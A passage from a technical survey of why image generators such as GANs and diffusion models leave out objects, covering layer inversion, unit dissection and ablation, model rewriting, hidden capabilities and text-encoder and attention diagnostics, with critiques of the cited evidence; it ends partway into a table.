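1. For each layer g_i, train a small network e_i to run it backwards. The training data come from the generator: sample a z, then record what enters the layer, r_(i−1), and what leaves it, r_i. The loss is ‖r_(i−1) − e_i(r_i)‖ + 0.01 ‖r_i − g_i(e_i(r_i))‖, so e_i mainly learns to recover the layer's input and, with much less weight, to preserve its output.
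2. Chain these networks into one encoder, E, which maps a picture to an estimate of z, and fine-tune the whole chain.
3. For a photograph x, compute z₀ = E(x) and pass it through the early layers, adding a correction δ_i after each. Gradient descent picks the corrections that minimise ℓ(x, G_f(r)) + Σ‖δ_i‖². Here ℓ measures how far the two pictures differ in their pixels and in an image classifier's features, and the second term keeps the corrections small.
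4. Compare the photograph with the reconstruction G_f(r) and see which objects have disappeared.

On the 100 GAN-made pictures, an encoder trained in one piece was only marginally better than gradient descent on z, and combining the two improved results slightly more. The encoder trained layer by layer was much better at recovering the network's internal features. Its estimate of z was inaccurate, but the fourth-layer features produced from that estimate had a 95.5% correlation with the true ones. Full layer inversion reproduced both the features and the pixels with over 99% accuracy.

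With photographs, by contrast, the church generator's reconstructions left out large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence entirely. They also lost some architectural styles but kept the building's overall shape. When Bau and colleagues gave the bedroom generator a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, the reconstruction looked like a bed with a white sheet.

They argue that because the search is so accurate on the generator's own pictures, it is probably not the reason something is missing from a reconstructed photograph. More likely, G_f cannot render the missing part, in which case G cannot either.

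### Weak points in the argument

If G_f cannot draw something, it follows logically that G cannot either. But inferring from a failed search that G_f cannot draw it relies on the accuracy figure, which was measured on pictures that probably contained very few people. If the generator drew a person once in 1,000 pictures, a test set of 100 would have a 90% chance of containing none. The test shows that layer inversion recovers ordinary churches, but it is little evidence of whether inversion would recover a church with people, if the generator could make one.

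The encoder has the same weakness, because it learned only from generated pictures. Given a photograph of a crowd, it may well return the z of an empty church. Step 3 then keeps that z₀ fixed and penalises large corrections, so the search covers only a neighbourhood of its starting point, not the whole range of G_f. A useful control would be to collect any generated pictures that contain people and check whether layer inversion reproduces them. Repeating the search from several starting points with a weaker penalty would also help.

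However, the errors were selective. A search that stopped at a poor solution would tend to spoil the whole picture, but here the people vanished while much of the scene around them survived. People were also among the objects that were scarce in the separate pixel counts. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the generator had at least great difficulty drawing large human figures, though it is still an inference that it could not draw them at all.

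A search for the input that reproduces a picture can fail even when the generator can make that picture. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, searches on the original StyleGAN's own pictures often returned versions with the wrong background. The same search recovered StyleGAN2's own pictures almost perfectly, but its versions of photographs from the training set still showed clear differences. A failed search is therefore stronger evidence that StyleGAN2 cannot make a picture than that the original StyleGAN cannot.

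Failure can also depend on where an object is. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) inverted a StyleGAN trained on aligned photographs of faces. When they moved a face 140 pixels to the right, the search did not return a valid face. The generator could draw faces, but not in that position. Likewise, a church generator that fails to reproduce one crowd might still produce a single figure in a doorway.

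### When a good reconstruction proves too little

A successful reconstruction by G_f does not prove that G can draw the object, because G_f may need an r that no z produces. Bau and colleagues therefore describe layer inversion as an upper bound on what G can do. For a lower bound, they suggest using the encoder's z₀ directly or improving it by gradient descent on z alone. Every picture found this way is a real output of G, so if a person appears in one, G can draw people. If a person appears with layer inversion but not with these methods, it remains undecided whether G can draw people.

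The gap between the bounds can be very large. StyleGAN normally feeds one list of 512 numbers to all its layers. Abdal and colleagues allowed a different list for each of 18 layer inputs, an extended space known as W+. A generator trained only on human faces then reproduced cats, dogs, paintings and cars fairly well. With a single shared list, the results were poor. Blends between two reconstructed pictures of different kinds, such as a cat and a car, showed the contours of human faces. Abdal and colleagues suspect that the early layers still formed a face and the later ones painted over it.

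*Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) concludes that in such cases the generator "merely draws the pixels". It adds that even photographs of faces often end up in poor regions of W+, where blending them with other pictures gives bad results. A search with more freedom therefore gives weaker evidence about the generator's normal output when it succeeds, and stronger evidence when it fails.

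Later methods differ mainly in how they use this freedom. *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (2022) describes a technique that optimises one layer after another and so "extends the range" of the generator, much as layer inversion does. *Score-Guided Intermediate Layer Optimization* (2022) found that this technique produces artefacts and unnatural colours. To fix this, it trains a second model on the generator's intermediate representations and uses it to steer the search towards plausible ones. Restricting layer inversion in this way would make a successful inversion more convincing.

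Unusual photographs remain difficult to reconstruct. *GAN Inversion for Out-of-Range Images with Geometric Transformations* (2021) reports that even W+ has no suitable code for them and uses a less constrained space. *GAN Inversion* (2021), a survey, notes that photographs with attributes absent from the training data can give unexpected results. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023), which keeps the search close to the generator's normal inputs, lost a woman's earrings and the lettering on a man's hat, and reconstructed faces turned far from the camera poorly. These failures are consistent with a GAN being unable to produce uncommon details, but each result depends on the particular search method used.

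### Diffusion models can reach almost any picture

A GAN can produce only a small fraction of all possible images, but a diffusion model starts from noise with as many numbers as the image it produces. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that common designs of this kind can produce any image from some starting noise, almost regardless of training. The result applies to deterministic samplers, which add no fresh noise during generation.

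The proof works one step at a time. A step adds an update to the current image x, giving x + f(N(x)). N is a normalisation layer, which limits the size of what enters the rest of the network, so the update can never exceed some size M. To reach a target y, the step needs an x that satisfies

x = y − f(N(x)).

The right-hand side lies within distance M of y for every x, so it defines a continuous map from the ball of radius M around y into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is the required x. Repeating the argument backwards through all the steps gives a starting noise. In Stable Diffusion, the steps operate on a compressed version of the image, so the result applies to that version, and the decoder that expands it into pixels could still limit which images the model can produce.

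These models can therefore nearly always produce the content from some input noise, but that noise may be so unusual that random sampling would never generate it. It therefore matters how probable the right noise is. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) measured this for concepts that later training had removed from Stable Diffusion. The noise that produced pictures of a removed concept was often about as likely as the noise that produced ordinary pictures. However, the probability of the content depends on the share of all noise that leads to it, which the likelihood of a single noise pattern doesn't measure.

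Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, improved images of rare concepts by searching for better starting noise. They first had Stable Diffusion draw 100 pictures of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For the quarter of classes rarest in its training data, a classifier recognised only about half of the pictures, even though many of these classes had thousands of training examples. Their method, SeedSelect, takes a few reference photographs of a class and adjusts the starting noise until the generated picture resembles them, without changing the prompt or the model's weights.

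SeedSelect produced recognisable pictures of rare classes more often than the competing methods, according to both classifiers and human raters. Image quality hardly changed, with an FID of 6.5 against 6.4 for ordinary sampling. Samuel and colleagues suggest that training pairs a common concept with noise from most of the available space but a rare one with noise from only a small part of it, so most random starts are unfamiliar for the rare concept. If so, the model can draw rare concepts but seldom does. However, SeedSelect used reference photographs to guide its search, and the theorem shows that any picture can be produced from some noise. Checking that the noise SeedSelect finds is typical of random noise would strengthen their explanation.

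### When the prompt is at fault

A prompt can also fail even when a text-to-image model is able to draw what it describes. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* by following small diffusion models through training. They trained the models on 32-by-32-pixel images of large red, large blue and small red circles, 2,048 of each. They tested whether the models could draw a small blue circle, a combination absent from the training data.

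At intervals during training, the researchers tried three ways of getting one:

- Ordinary prompting gave the model the values for "small" and "blue".
- Overprompting exaggerated the colour, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).
- A latent intervention added or subtracted the components for particular concepts, such as blue, in the model's internal representation of the prompt.

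In some of the five runs, ordinary prompts worked almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, but in others they never did. Overprompting and the latent intervention worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. A researcher who had tested only ordinary prompts would have concluded that some of these models could not draw small blue circles.

The same interventions failed earlier in training, which suggests that they uncover an ability the model has already learned rather than supply it. Park and colleagues also took the prompt-processing part of the network from the end of a successful run and put it into earlier versions of the model. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the interventions. The network had apparently learned to draw the combination before it learned to connect it to the prompt.

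Incomplete captions widened the gap between overprompting and ordinary prompting. In another experiment, the researchers hid the word "red" in half of the training captions for red triangles, then asked the model for a blue triangle, which it had never seen. Overprompting succeeded every time after about 1,000 training steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. When "red" was hidden in all of those captions, the model drew red triangles when asked for blue ones.

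The most realistic test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and left women wearing hats out of the training data. Ordinary prompts never produced the missing combination in two million training steps, but latent interventions did. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simple synthetic images. Like layer inversion, a latent intervention may set internal values that no prompt can produce, so it shows only what the later layers can draw. Overprompting changes only the input, so when it succeeds, it shows directly that the model can draw the image from a prompt.

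### Later tests of hidden capabilities

In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) examined how such gaps depend on the training data. Their training images showed one coloured shape partly behind another, in 54 combinations with 1,000 images each. They made a concept rarer, left it out of the captions, or made two concepts always appear together. They then compared prompting with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. They optimised this vector on images of the target while keeping the model's weights frozen.

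Prompting deteriorated quickly as the data got worse, but steering often still worked. Steering's success rate rose sharply once the number of training images containing the concept passed a low threshold. It also depended on where in the network the researchers added the vector. When the captions never named a concept, the models could not separate it from the others, and steering did not reliably produce it. A vector optimised on pictures of the target could in principle supply the missing information itself, but it cannot always do so, or steering would have worked in every condition.

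By this standard, the 50 prompts that failed to make Kandinsky draw a bird feeder tested only prompting, and steering might still produce one.

*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) suggests that the small experiments were unusually favourable, because earlier successes, including those of Park and colleagues, involved single objects and training data that densely covered the possible combinations. The small-blue-circle models, for instance, were trained on three of the four combinations. When more combinations were held out of training, accuracy on the unseen ones fell. Assigning attributes to objects was easiest, counting was harder, and spatial relations were hardest, which matches Bhatnagar's result on positions. The paper presents this as a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models, but low accuracy alone does not establish that, since the models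 with hidden capabilities also scored badly under ordinary prompts.

*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the limitation is fundamental. Its method finds peaks in a trained diffusion model's learned distribution that are relevant to the requested combination. It turns each peak into a simple local model, multiplies these models together and uses the product to guide sampling. This produced combinations absent from the training data, which suggests that the network had already learned the parts. However, the added procedure does the combining, so the result does not show that the diffusion model could combine the parts unaided. The method also assumes that the model has learned each part, so it offers no way to draw an unfamiliar object.

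## Finding the units inside a GAN that draw an object

Inversion and steering can show that a model is able to draw something, but not which part of the network draws it. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for locating those parts in a GAN. The paper mostly studies Progressive GANs, the design that later turned out to leave people out of its images of churches.

Each layer of the generator outputs a stack of small maps over the picture. Each map, or channel, is a unit, and the number at each position is the unit's activation there. Layer 4 of a Progressive GAN has 512 units, each with a map of 8 by 8 positions, so each position covers 32 by 32 pixels in a picture 256 pixels wide.

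Let r be the output of such a layer. The early layers compute r from the random input z, and the later layers, f, turn r into the picture x = f(r). If the picture shows a table, r must contain the information that produced the table. Bau and colleagues asked whether a small group of units carries that information, and whether changing those units changes the table.

### Matching units to objects

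The first half of the method labels each unit with an object:

1. Generate a set of pictures and mark the pixels of each object with a segmentation network.
2. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the picture and keep the region where its activation exceeds a threshold.
3. Count the pixels that lie in both this region and the object, and divide by the number that lie in either. The result is the intersection over union (IoU), which runs from 0 to 1.
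4. Label the unit with the object class that gives the highest IoU.

For unit u and object class c, the formula is

IoU(u, c) = E|(r_u > t) ∧ s_c(x)| / E|(r_u > t) ∨ s_c(x)|,

where r_u is the enlarged map, t is the threshold, s_c(x) marks the object's pixels in picture x, and E is the average over generated pictures. The symbol ∧ means "both" and ∨ means "either". Bau and colleagues chose t for each pair of unit and class on a separate set of pictures. They took the value that made the unit's region most informative about the object's, measured as the mutual information of the two divided by their joint entropy.

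In a generator of dining rooms, unit 65 of layer 3 matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. If the unit's region and the tables covered equal areas, about half of each would overlap the other. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the unit was not tied to one pattern of pixels. Part of the mismatch may come from errors in the segmentation network. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), reports that the network's own average IoU on objects was only 0.234.

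IoU is a sound choice of score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores by making the correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether each score fell. IoU was one of five that passed both tests. The common practice of looking only at the inputs that activate a unit most did not pass. If a unit responds to pets, all its top pictures show animals, so "animal" fits them as well as "pet" does. IoU also counts the animals that leave the unit inactive, so "animal" scores lower than "pet".

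Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a class if its IoU was above 0.05 and its region agreed with the object's on more than 75% of pixels. An unrelated unit can meet both cutoffs for some fairly large objects. If an object covers 12% of all pixels and the unit's region covers a random 12%, the IoU is about 0.06 and 79% of pixels agree.

The units that matched objects were mostly in the middle layers of the network. In a generator of living rooms, almost no units in the first layer matched an object, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or parts of objects. From layer 10 on, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. Several units usually matched the same object. For example, 65 of the 512 units in layer 4 matched sofas.

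### Forcing units off and on

A match doesn't show that a unit draws the object. A unit active wherever there is a table might draw only the table's shadow. The second half of the method therefore changes the units and measures the effect on the picture.

Ablation sets a group of units, U, to zero. Insertion sets them to fixed high values, k, which are the units' average activations at positions where the object is present. All other units keep their activations. The average causal effect of the group on object class c is

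δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)],

where x_on is the picture with the units forced on, x_off is the picture with them forced off, and E averages over pictures and positions. In words, it is the amount of the object with the units on minus the amount with them off. Bau and colleagues divided this by the amount in unaltered pictures, so that they could compare rare objects with common ones. If windows normally cover 4% of a picture, but 6% with the units on and 1% with them off, the effect is (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25.

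Objects tend to depend on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Instead of trying them all, Bau and colleagues gave each unit a weight α between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.3, ablation removes 30% of the unit's activation, and insertion moves it 30% of the way to k. Gradient descent then looks for the weights that minimise

−δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖.

The first term favours a large causal effect. The second penalises large weights, with strength λ, and so favours a small group of units. The search starts from weights proportional to the IoU scores. When it ends, the researchers keep the 20 units with the largest weights.

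### Which objects they could remove

In a generator of conference rooms, setting 20 of the 512 units to zero removed most of the people. Zeroing other groups of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. In bedrooms, windows were hard to remove too. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is easy to remove if the generator has learned to treat it as optional, as curtains are in a conference room but chairs are not. Another possibility is that chairs depend on more than 20 units. Zeroing larger groups and checking how much of the rest of the picture stays intact would help separate the two explanations.

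Progressive GANs trained on churches and bedrooms drew too few people, but the conference-room generator had separate units for a person's head and body, so the design does not prevent a generator from learning to draw people. The difference must come from something else, such as how often people appear in the training photographs, how large they are, or how training went.

The method can also remove defects. The researchers looked at the ten pictures that activated each unit most and flagged 20 units that produced visible artifacts, which took about ten minutes. Setting these units to zero cut the Fréchet Inception Distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while setting 20 random units to zero left it at 43.17. Human raters judged the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random units. But the distance was measured on pictures in which the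 artifact units were highly active, so the improvement on ordinary output is probably smaller.

In the 2020 follow-up, Bau and colleagues set 20 tree units in a church generator to zero, which removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. Where trees had hidden part of a building, walls and windows now appeared. The researchers conclude that the generator computes more of the scene than it shows. If so, content can be missing from a picture but present in the layers that produced it. But the later layers might have filled the gap based on the surrounding wall. Researchers could test this by training a probe to detect windows behind the trees in the unaltered activations.

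### When later layers cancel an object

Switching units on does not always produce the object. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers switched on 20 door units at a single position in layer 4 of a church generator. This often produced a door on a building, with a size, angle and style that suited the wall, but it produced nothing in the sky or on a tree. The follow-up repeated the test at every position in 10,000 pictures. Doors were easiest to add where there was already a window and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky.

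Bau and colleagues traced the inserted door signal through the rest of the network. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12, but its effect on the last layers was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers therefore respond to the same signal differently depending on what surrounds it. The paper left open how they suppress it.

An object could therefore be missing from a picture even though the early layers activate its units. The experiment shows that later layers can cancel an object in this way, but not that this causes any omissions in normal use, because the early layers may never activate door units at full strength among sky units without intervention. Better evidence would be unaltered pictures in which an object is absent even though its units are strongly active.

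Later work showed that a small edit can change some of these rules about context. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, treated one layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A key is the set of features that enters the layer at one position, such as those for the top of a tower. The value is the pattern that the layer outputs there, such as a dome. If W is the layer's weight matrix, then value ≈ W × key. To attach a new value v* to a key k*, they changed the weights to

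W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ,

where W₀ is the old matrix and C records how the features of ordinary keys vary together. The vector Λ sets the size of the change so that k* now gives v*. This is a rank-one edit: it alters the layer's output only to the extent that the input points in one particular direction, so most other content stays the same.

One such edit made trees grow out of church towers, turning about 49% of dome pixels into tree pixels. Another reversed a rule in a kitchen generator, so that adding windows made the reflections on tables weaker instead of stronger. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) presents this work as a response to the failure to generate doors in the sky. None of the published edits puts a door in the sky, but they make it plausible that changing one layer could allow it.

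### Batch statistics and the variety of units

A discriminator that evaluates each picture separately cannot detect that all the pictures in a batch look alike. One remedy is to give it a statistic that measures how much the pictures in a batch vary.

Bau and colleagues found that units in a Progressive GAN trained with this statistic matched over 40% more types of objects, parts and materials than units in one trained without it. Also normalising the activations at each position raised the number of units that matched a class by 19%. So when training discourages uniform output, the network's units also represent a wider range of things. This fits the idea that some content is missing because the generator never develops units for it.

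This evidence is indirect, however, because the comparison did not check whether the newly matched objects had been missing from the earlier generator's pictures. The statistic also made the pictures more realistic, which may have helped the segmentation network recognise objects that were already there. Poor pictures can also skew the count. In an older bedroom generator, WGAN-GP, distorted pictures led the segmentation network to label units as "sky", "ground" and "building".

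### Does a dropped object have units?

A generator that never draws people may lack units for drawing them, or it may have those units but early layers that never activate them. Restoring people would require teaching the later layers something new if the units are missing, but might take only a small change to what activates them if they exist. The 2018 paper describes units for objects that the generators drew, and the 2019 paper by Bau and colleagues identifies objects that they didn't draw, but neither reports a search for the units of a dropped object.

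The dissection method cannot directly determine whether a generator has person units if none of its pictures contain a person. In that case, s_c(x) is zero everywhere, so every unit's IoU with people is zero even if the generator has person units. Insertion uses the units' average activations where people are present, and there are no such places. Calculating the normalised causal effect would require dividing by zero.

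Layer inversion is a partial substitute. If layer 4 had dormant units for people, the search could in principle have switched them on, but the reconstructions still left out large figures. This suggests that the generator lacks units for drawing people, although dormant units may need larger changes than the search's penalty allowed. The units could also be in a later layer, where no setting of layer 4 activates them.

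The edits to single layers gave clearer results for new combinations of familiar things. In a StyleGAN2 generator of horses, a user copied a hat from a rider in one generated picture, pasted it onto a horse's head in another and marked a few more horse heads. After a rank-one edit, horses in many poses wore hats. Bau and colleagues report that neither the training photographs nor the original generator's output included a horse in a hat. The layers after the edited one had not changed, so they could already draw a hat on a horse. What had been missing was the link between horse heads and hats. (The researchers sampled with truncation, which narrows the output, so the original generator may have been slightly less limited than it appeared.)

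They also edited a StyleGAN2 church generator to add crowds in front of the buildings. In their editing tool, users copy objects from pictures the generator has made. If the crowds came from such a picture, this generator could already draw people but did so too rarely. The generator that dropped people in the 2019 study was a Progressive GAN, so this result does not show what that model was missing.

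Among diffusion models, the best example is the celebrity model of Park and colleagues, which drew women in hats only when the researchers intervened on its latents. Ordinary prompts for a woman in a hat produced images close to those of women without hats. Judging by the images alone, this omission looks much like the missing people in the churches. A model that cleanly omits an object may therefore still be able to draw it.

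Several experiments have found that models had working machinery for new combinations of things they already draw, but that it was never triggered. It is still unknown whether the same is true for a whole class of object, such as people in the church generator, although the failed inversions suggest that the machinery was poor or absent. Researchers could generate perhaps a million churches, collect any that contain people, and use them to find candidate units to switch on in other images. If no churches contained people, they could search directly for activations that make the segmentation network label something as a person. Someone would have to check the resulting pictures, because such a search can also find meaningless patterns that the network mislabels as people.

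### Why a missing unit is weak evidence

If switching on a unit always makes people appear, the generator can draw people. Failing to find such a unit is much weaker evidence that it can't. For example, no unit in the first layer of the living-room generator matches sofas, even though the layer's output contains all the information that the later layers need to draw one. A researcher who examined only that layer would wrongly conclude that the generator had no representation of sofas.

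One reason is that a network can store two things in two units without giving either its own unit. Suppose a and b are the strengths of "tree" and "door". The network could store them as

u₁ = (a + b)/√2 and u₂ = (a − b)/√2.

Each unit responds to both trees and doors, so neither matches one object well. No information is lost, because (u₁ + u₂)/√2 equals a exactly, but setting u₁ to zero would disturb both objects.

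Networks may also store more features than they have units, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call superposition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The features must then share units and can interfere with one another. Sharing works best when each feature is rarely active, because two features that overlap will seldom be present together. A rare object may therefore be especially likely to lack a unit of its own, and training also penalizes a model least for omitting rare objects.

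Units with several meanings are common. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a unit in a vision model that responds to both circles and squares, and takes it as evidence of superposition. However, the tree-and-door example produces the same mixed responses without superposition. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. With or without superposition, content can be present in a model that has no dedicated unit for it.

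Content may also have backup units. In a kitchen generator, the strength of unit 314 predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would have a large window. Yet the generator often drew large windows while the unit was inactive, so other units could probably draw them too. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) similarly found that several units in a layer contribute to each type of artifact. Ablating the 20 units that its automatic score ranked highest did not remove one texture error, because they did not include all the units that caused it. Ablating 15 units chosen by hand removed the error.

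An experiment with watermarks compared zeroing units with changing a direction that cuts across them. The StyleGAN2 church generator sometimes copied the watermarks of stock photographs. Bau and colleagues counted them in 1,000 pictures after different changes:

| Change to the generator | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
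| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit to one layer | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 60 units also began to distort the churches, while the rank-one edit barely changed them. A single direction combining many units captured the watermarks better than any of the groups of units did.

The list of labels limits the search as well. Bau and colleagues asked people to describe all 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions shared a word. The automatic method gave a confident label to only 154 of these, and raters judged 149 of the labels accurate. It found no good match for the other 47, in some cases because the segmentation network had no suitable label. For example, the network had no class for the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, which one unit consistently marked. With the automatic method alone, about a quarter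 of the units that people could interpret would have looked meaningless.

### Single neurons in recent work

Since the GAN experiments, researchers have often turned to sparse autoencoders and similar tools because single units seemed too hard to interpret. Some recent results on language models suggest that single units are easier to interpret than researchers thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons carried the intermediate step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer.

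*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to look for groups of neurons behind many behaviours. It draws on Cammarata's proposal that many neurons that seem to have unrelated meanings respond to related patterns. If that is right, some units that look uninterpretable only lack a good description.

These findings support the GAN method's approach of looking for groups of units and testing them by intervention. They don't make a failed search more conclusive, because they concern behaviour that the models already show. Using sparse autoencoders doesn't make it more conclusive either. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. They also point out that a feature people can describe well may play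 no part in the network's computation. A learned dictionary can therefore miss content that the network uses or list content that it doesn't, so a feature's absence from the dictionary should be interpreted as cautiously as a missing unit.

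## Locating where a text-to-image model loses a requested object

When Stable Diffusion is given the prompt "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", it may draw only the bowl. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) calls this failure to draw a subject named in the prompt "catastrophic neglect". It is easier to notice than the missing people in the churches, because the prompt lists what should be there. It is also easier to trace, because researchers can test several parts of a text-to-image model separately.

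A text encoder, a neural network trained on text, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one per token. At each denoising step, attention layers in the denoiser, a second network, carry information from these vectors to regions of the picture. A requested cat could be missing because the training captions seldom described scenes like the one requested, because the encoder's vectors didn't preserve it, because attention didn't carry the information for "cat" to any region, because the first denoising steps left no room for it, or because later training changed the network. Researchers tell these causes apart by changing one part while keeping the rest fixed and checking whether the cat appears.

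### Captions and training data

Models leave out some content unless the user asks for it. *DIMCIM* (2025) compares how often an attribute appears when the prompt doesn't specify it with how often it appears when the prompt does. By default, the tested models drew wooden tables, passenger aeroplanes and perched birds, but some of them could draw a glass table, a military aeroplane or a flying bird on request.

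Comparing such defaults with the training data can suggest a cause, but isolating it requires training the same architecture on changed pictures or captions and checking whether the content returns. Park and colleagues did this on a small scale when they hid the word "red" in some captions.

*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can draw clocks that show a requested time. Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 put both hands within 6 degrees of the correct positions in fewer than 1% of pictures. The researchers then trained a small set of extra weights for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on synthetic clocks with exactly known times. They also gave the model each hand's angle directly, as a sine and a cosine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree have nearly the same values. After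 these changes, between 63% and 78% of the pictures showed the right time, depending on who or what read the clocks.

The original weights and the text encoder stayed the same, so the basic design did not prevent the model from drawing the right time. But the researchers changed both the training pictures and the way the time was stated. Separating the effects of these changes requires training the same extra weights on the same pictures with the times in ordinary words.

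### The text encoder

An encoder is a stack of layers, and normally only the vectors from the last layer reach the denoiser. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, drew pictures from the earlier layers too. Their method takes the vectors h from layer l, applies the encoder's final normalisation and passes the result to the unchanged denoiser:

picture = Diff(norm(h_l)).

If the image generated from an earlier layer's output is correct and the one from the last layer's is not, the encoder represented the content in a usable form and then lost it.

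They applied this to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Deep Floyd, which use different encoders, testing every fourth layer with four starting noises per prompt. In Deep Floyd, single objects emerged between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects only around layers 20 to 24. Common animals such as kangaroos appeared as early as layer 8, while uncommon ones mostly appeared only in the top layers.

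In about 80% of the failures on simple prompts, such as one coloured object or a cat in a box, an earlier layer of the encoder had yielded a correct picture. This was rare for uncommon animals and famous people, so the encoder probably never had the necessary information about them.

The 80% figure may overstate how much the last layers destroy, because each failed prompt had about six chances to succeed at earlier layers. Six independent attempts, each with a 24% chance of success, would produce at least one success about 81% of the time (1 − 0.76⁶). Choosing one earlier layer in advance and testing it on new prompts would give a fairer comparison.

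Toker and colleagues looked more closely at failed prompts for two coloured objects. In 40% of Deep Floyd's failures and 70% of Stable Diffusion's, at least one object never appeared in the right colour at any earlier layer. With "a black bird and a green bear", for example, the bear was black throughout, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. In the remaining failures, each object had appeared correctly at some layer, but the encoder did not combine them. In 11.9% of Deep Floyd's results for ordinary captions with two nouns, one object was visible at an earlier layer but the other later replaced it.

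*Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) feeds the text encoder's intermediate layers to the denoiser to recover requests such as a purple Earth. It argues that these layers carry more information than the final one. This must be true in a plain stack of layers, since each layer works only from the previous layer's output. But whether a requested object is omitted depends on how much of that information the denoiser can use. *TIE* (2026) instead uses the entropy of a word's token inside the encoder to estimate how likely its concept is to go missing.

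The picture can be wrong even when the encoder's output is adequate. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) studied the opposite failure, in which a model draws an object that the prompt mentions but that should not be visible. Linear probes could usually distinguish the encoder's output for such a prompt from its output for a prompt that does call for the object, but they stayed near chance at every layer for prompts that depend on perspective. Qwen-Image's encoder can also answer questions, and it usually answered correctly when asked whether the object would be visible, but the denoiser still drew the object.

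### Attention between words and picture regions

In Stable Diffusion, each region of the picture divides its attention among the tokens of the prompt, so a token such as "cat" may not get much attention from any region. Chefer and colleagues linked this to catastrophic neglect, in which the model leaves out a requested object, and tried to strengthen attention to neglected tokens during generation.

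They divided the picture into a 16-by-16 grid and let A_i(s) be the share of region i's attention that goes to subject s. After smoothing the map, so that a single stray region counted for less, they computed

L = max over s of [1 − max over i of A_i(s)].

The inner maximum finds the region that attends most to a subject, and the outer maximum finds the most neglected subject. During the first half of the 50 denoising steps, gradient descent adjusted the partly formed picture, not the network's weights, to lower L.

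When 65 respondents compared the results of four methods on prompts for two animals, they chose the corrected pictures 90.7% of the time and plain Stable Diffusion's 2.3% of the time. These percentages measure preference and don't show how often the second animal appeared. An automatic score for how well captions of the pictures matched the prompts also rose, from 0.767 to 0.806.

The corrected pictures came from the same encoder and denoiser, so the encoder's output must have contained enough information to draw the neglected animal, at least in the cases where it appeared. It is less clear that attention caused the omission, because the correction alters the partly formed picture, and a different starting noise might also have produced both animals. Comparing the corrected pictures with the best of several uncorrected ones would show how much the attention step adds.

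Newer models such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 put the word tokens and the picture's regions into one sequence, with attention running both ways, so a word's vector can change as the picture forms. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Baek, Lew and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on these vectors in FLUX.1-dev to predict whether the object would be missing from the finished picture. The best of 1,368 attention heads (parallel units within the attention layers) gave 91% accuracy, and 300 heads exceeded 80%.

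To test whether this signal matters, they shifted the vectors of the requested words toward "missing" by adding the average difference between the vectors of missing and present objects. This made more of the objects appear, not fewer. The signal may work as a cue that an object still needs drawing, since it is strong for every object at the start, before the model has drawn anything, and fades as the object emerges.

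| Requested objects | FLUX.1-dev | With the added signal |
|---|---|---|
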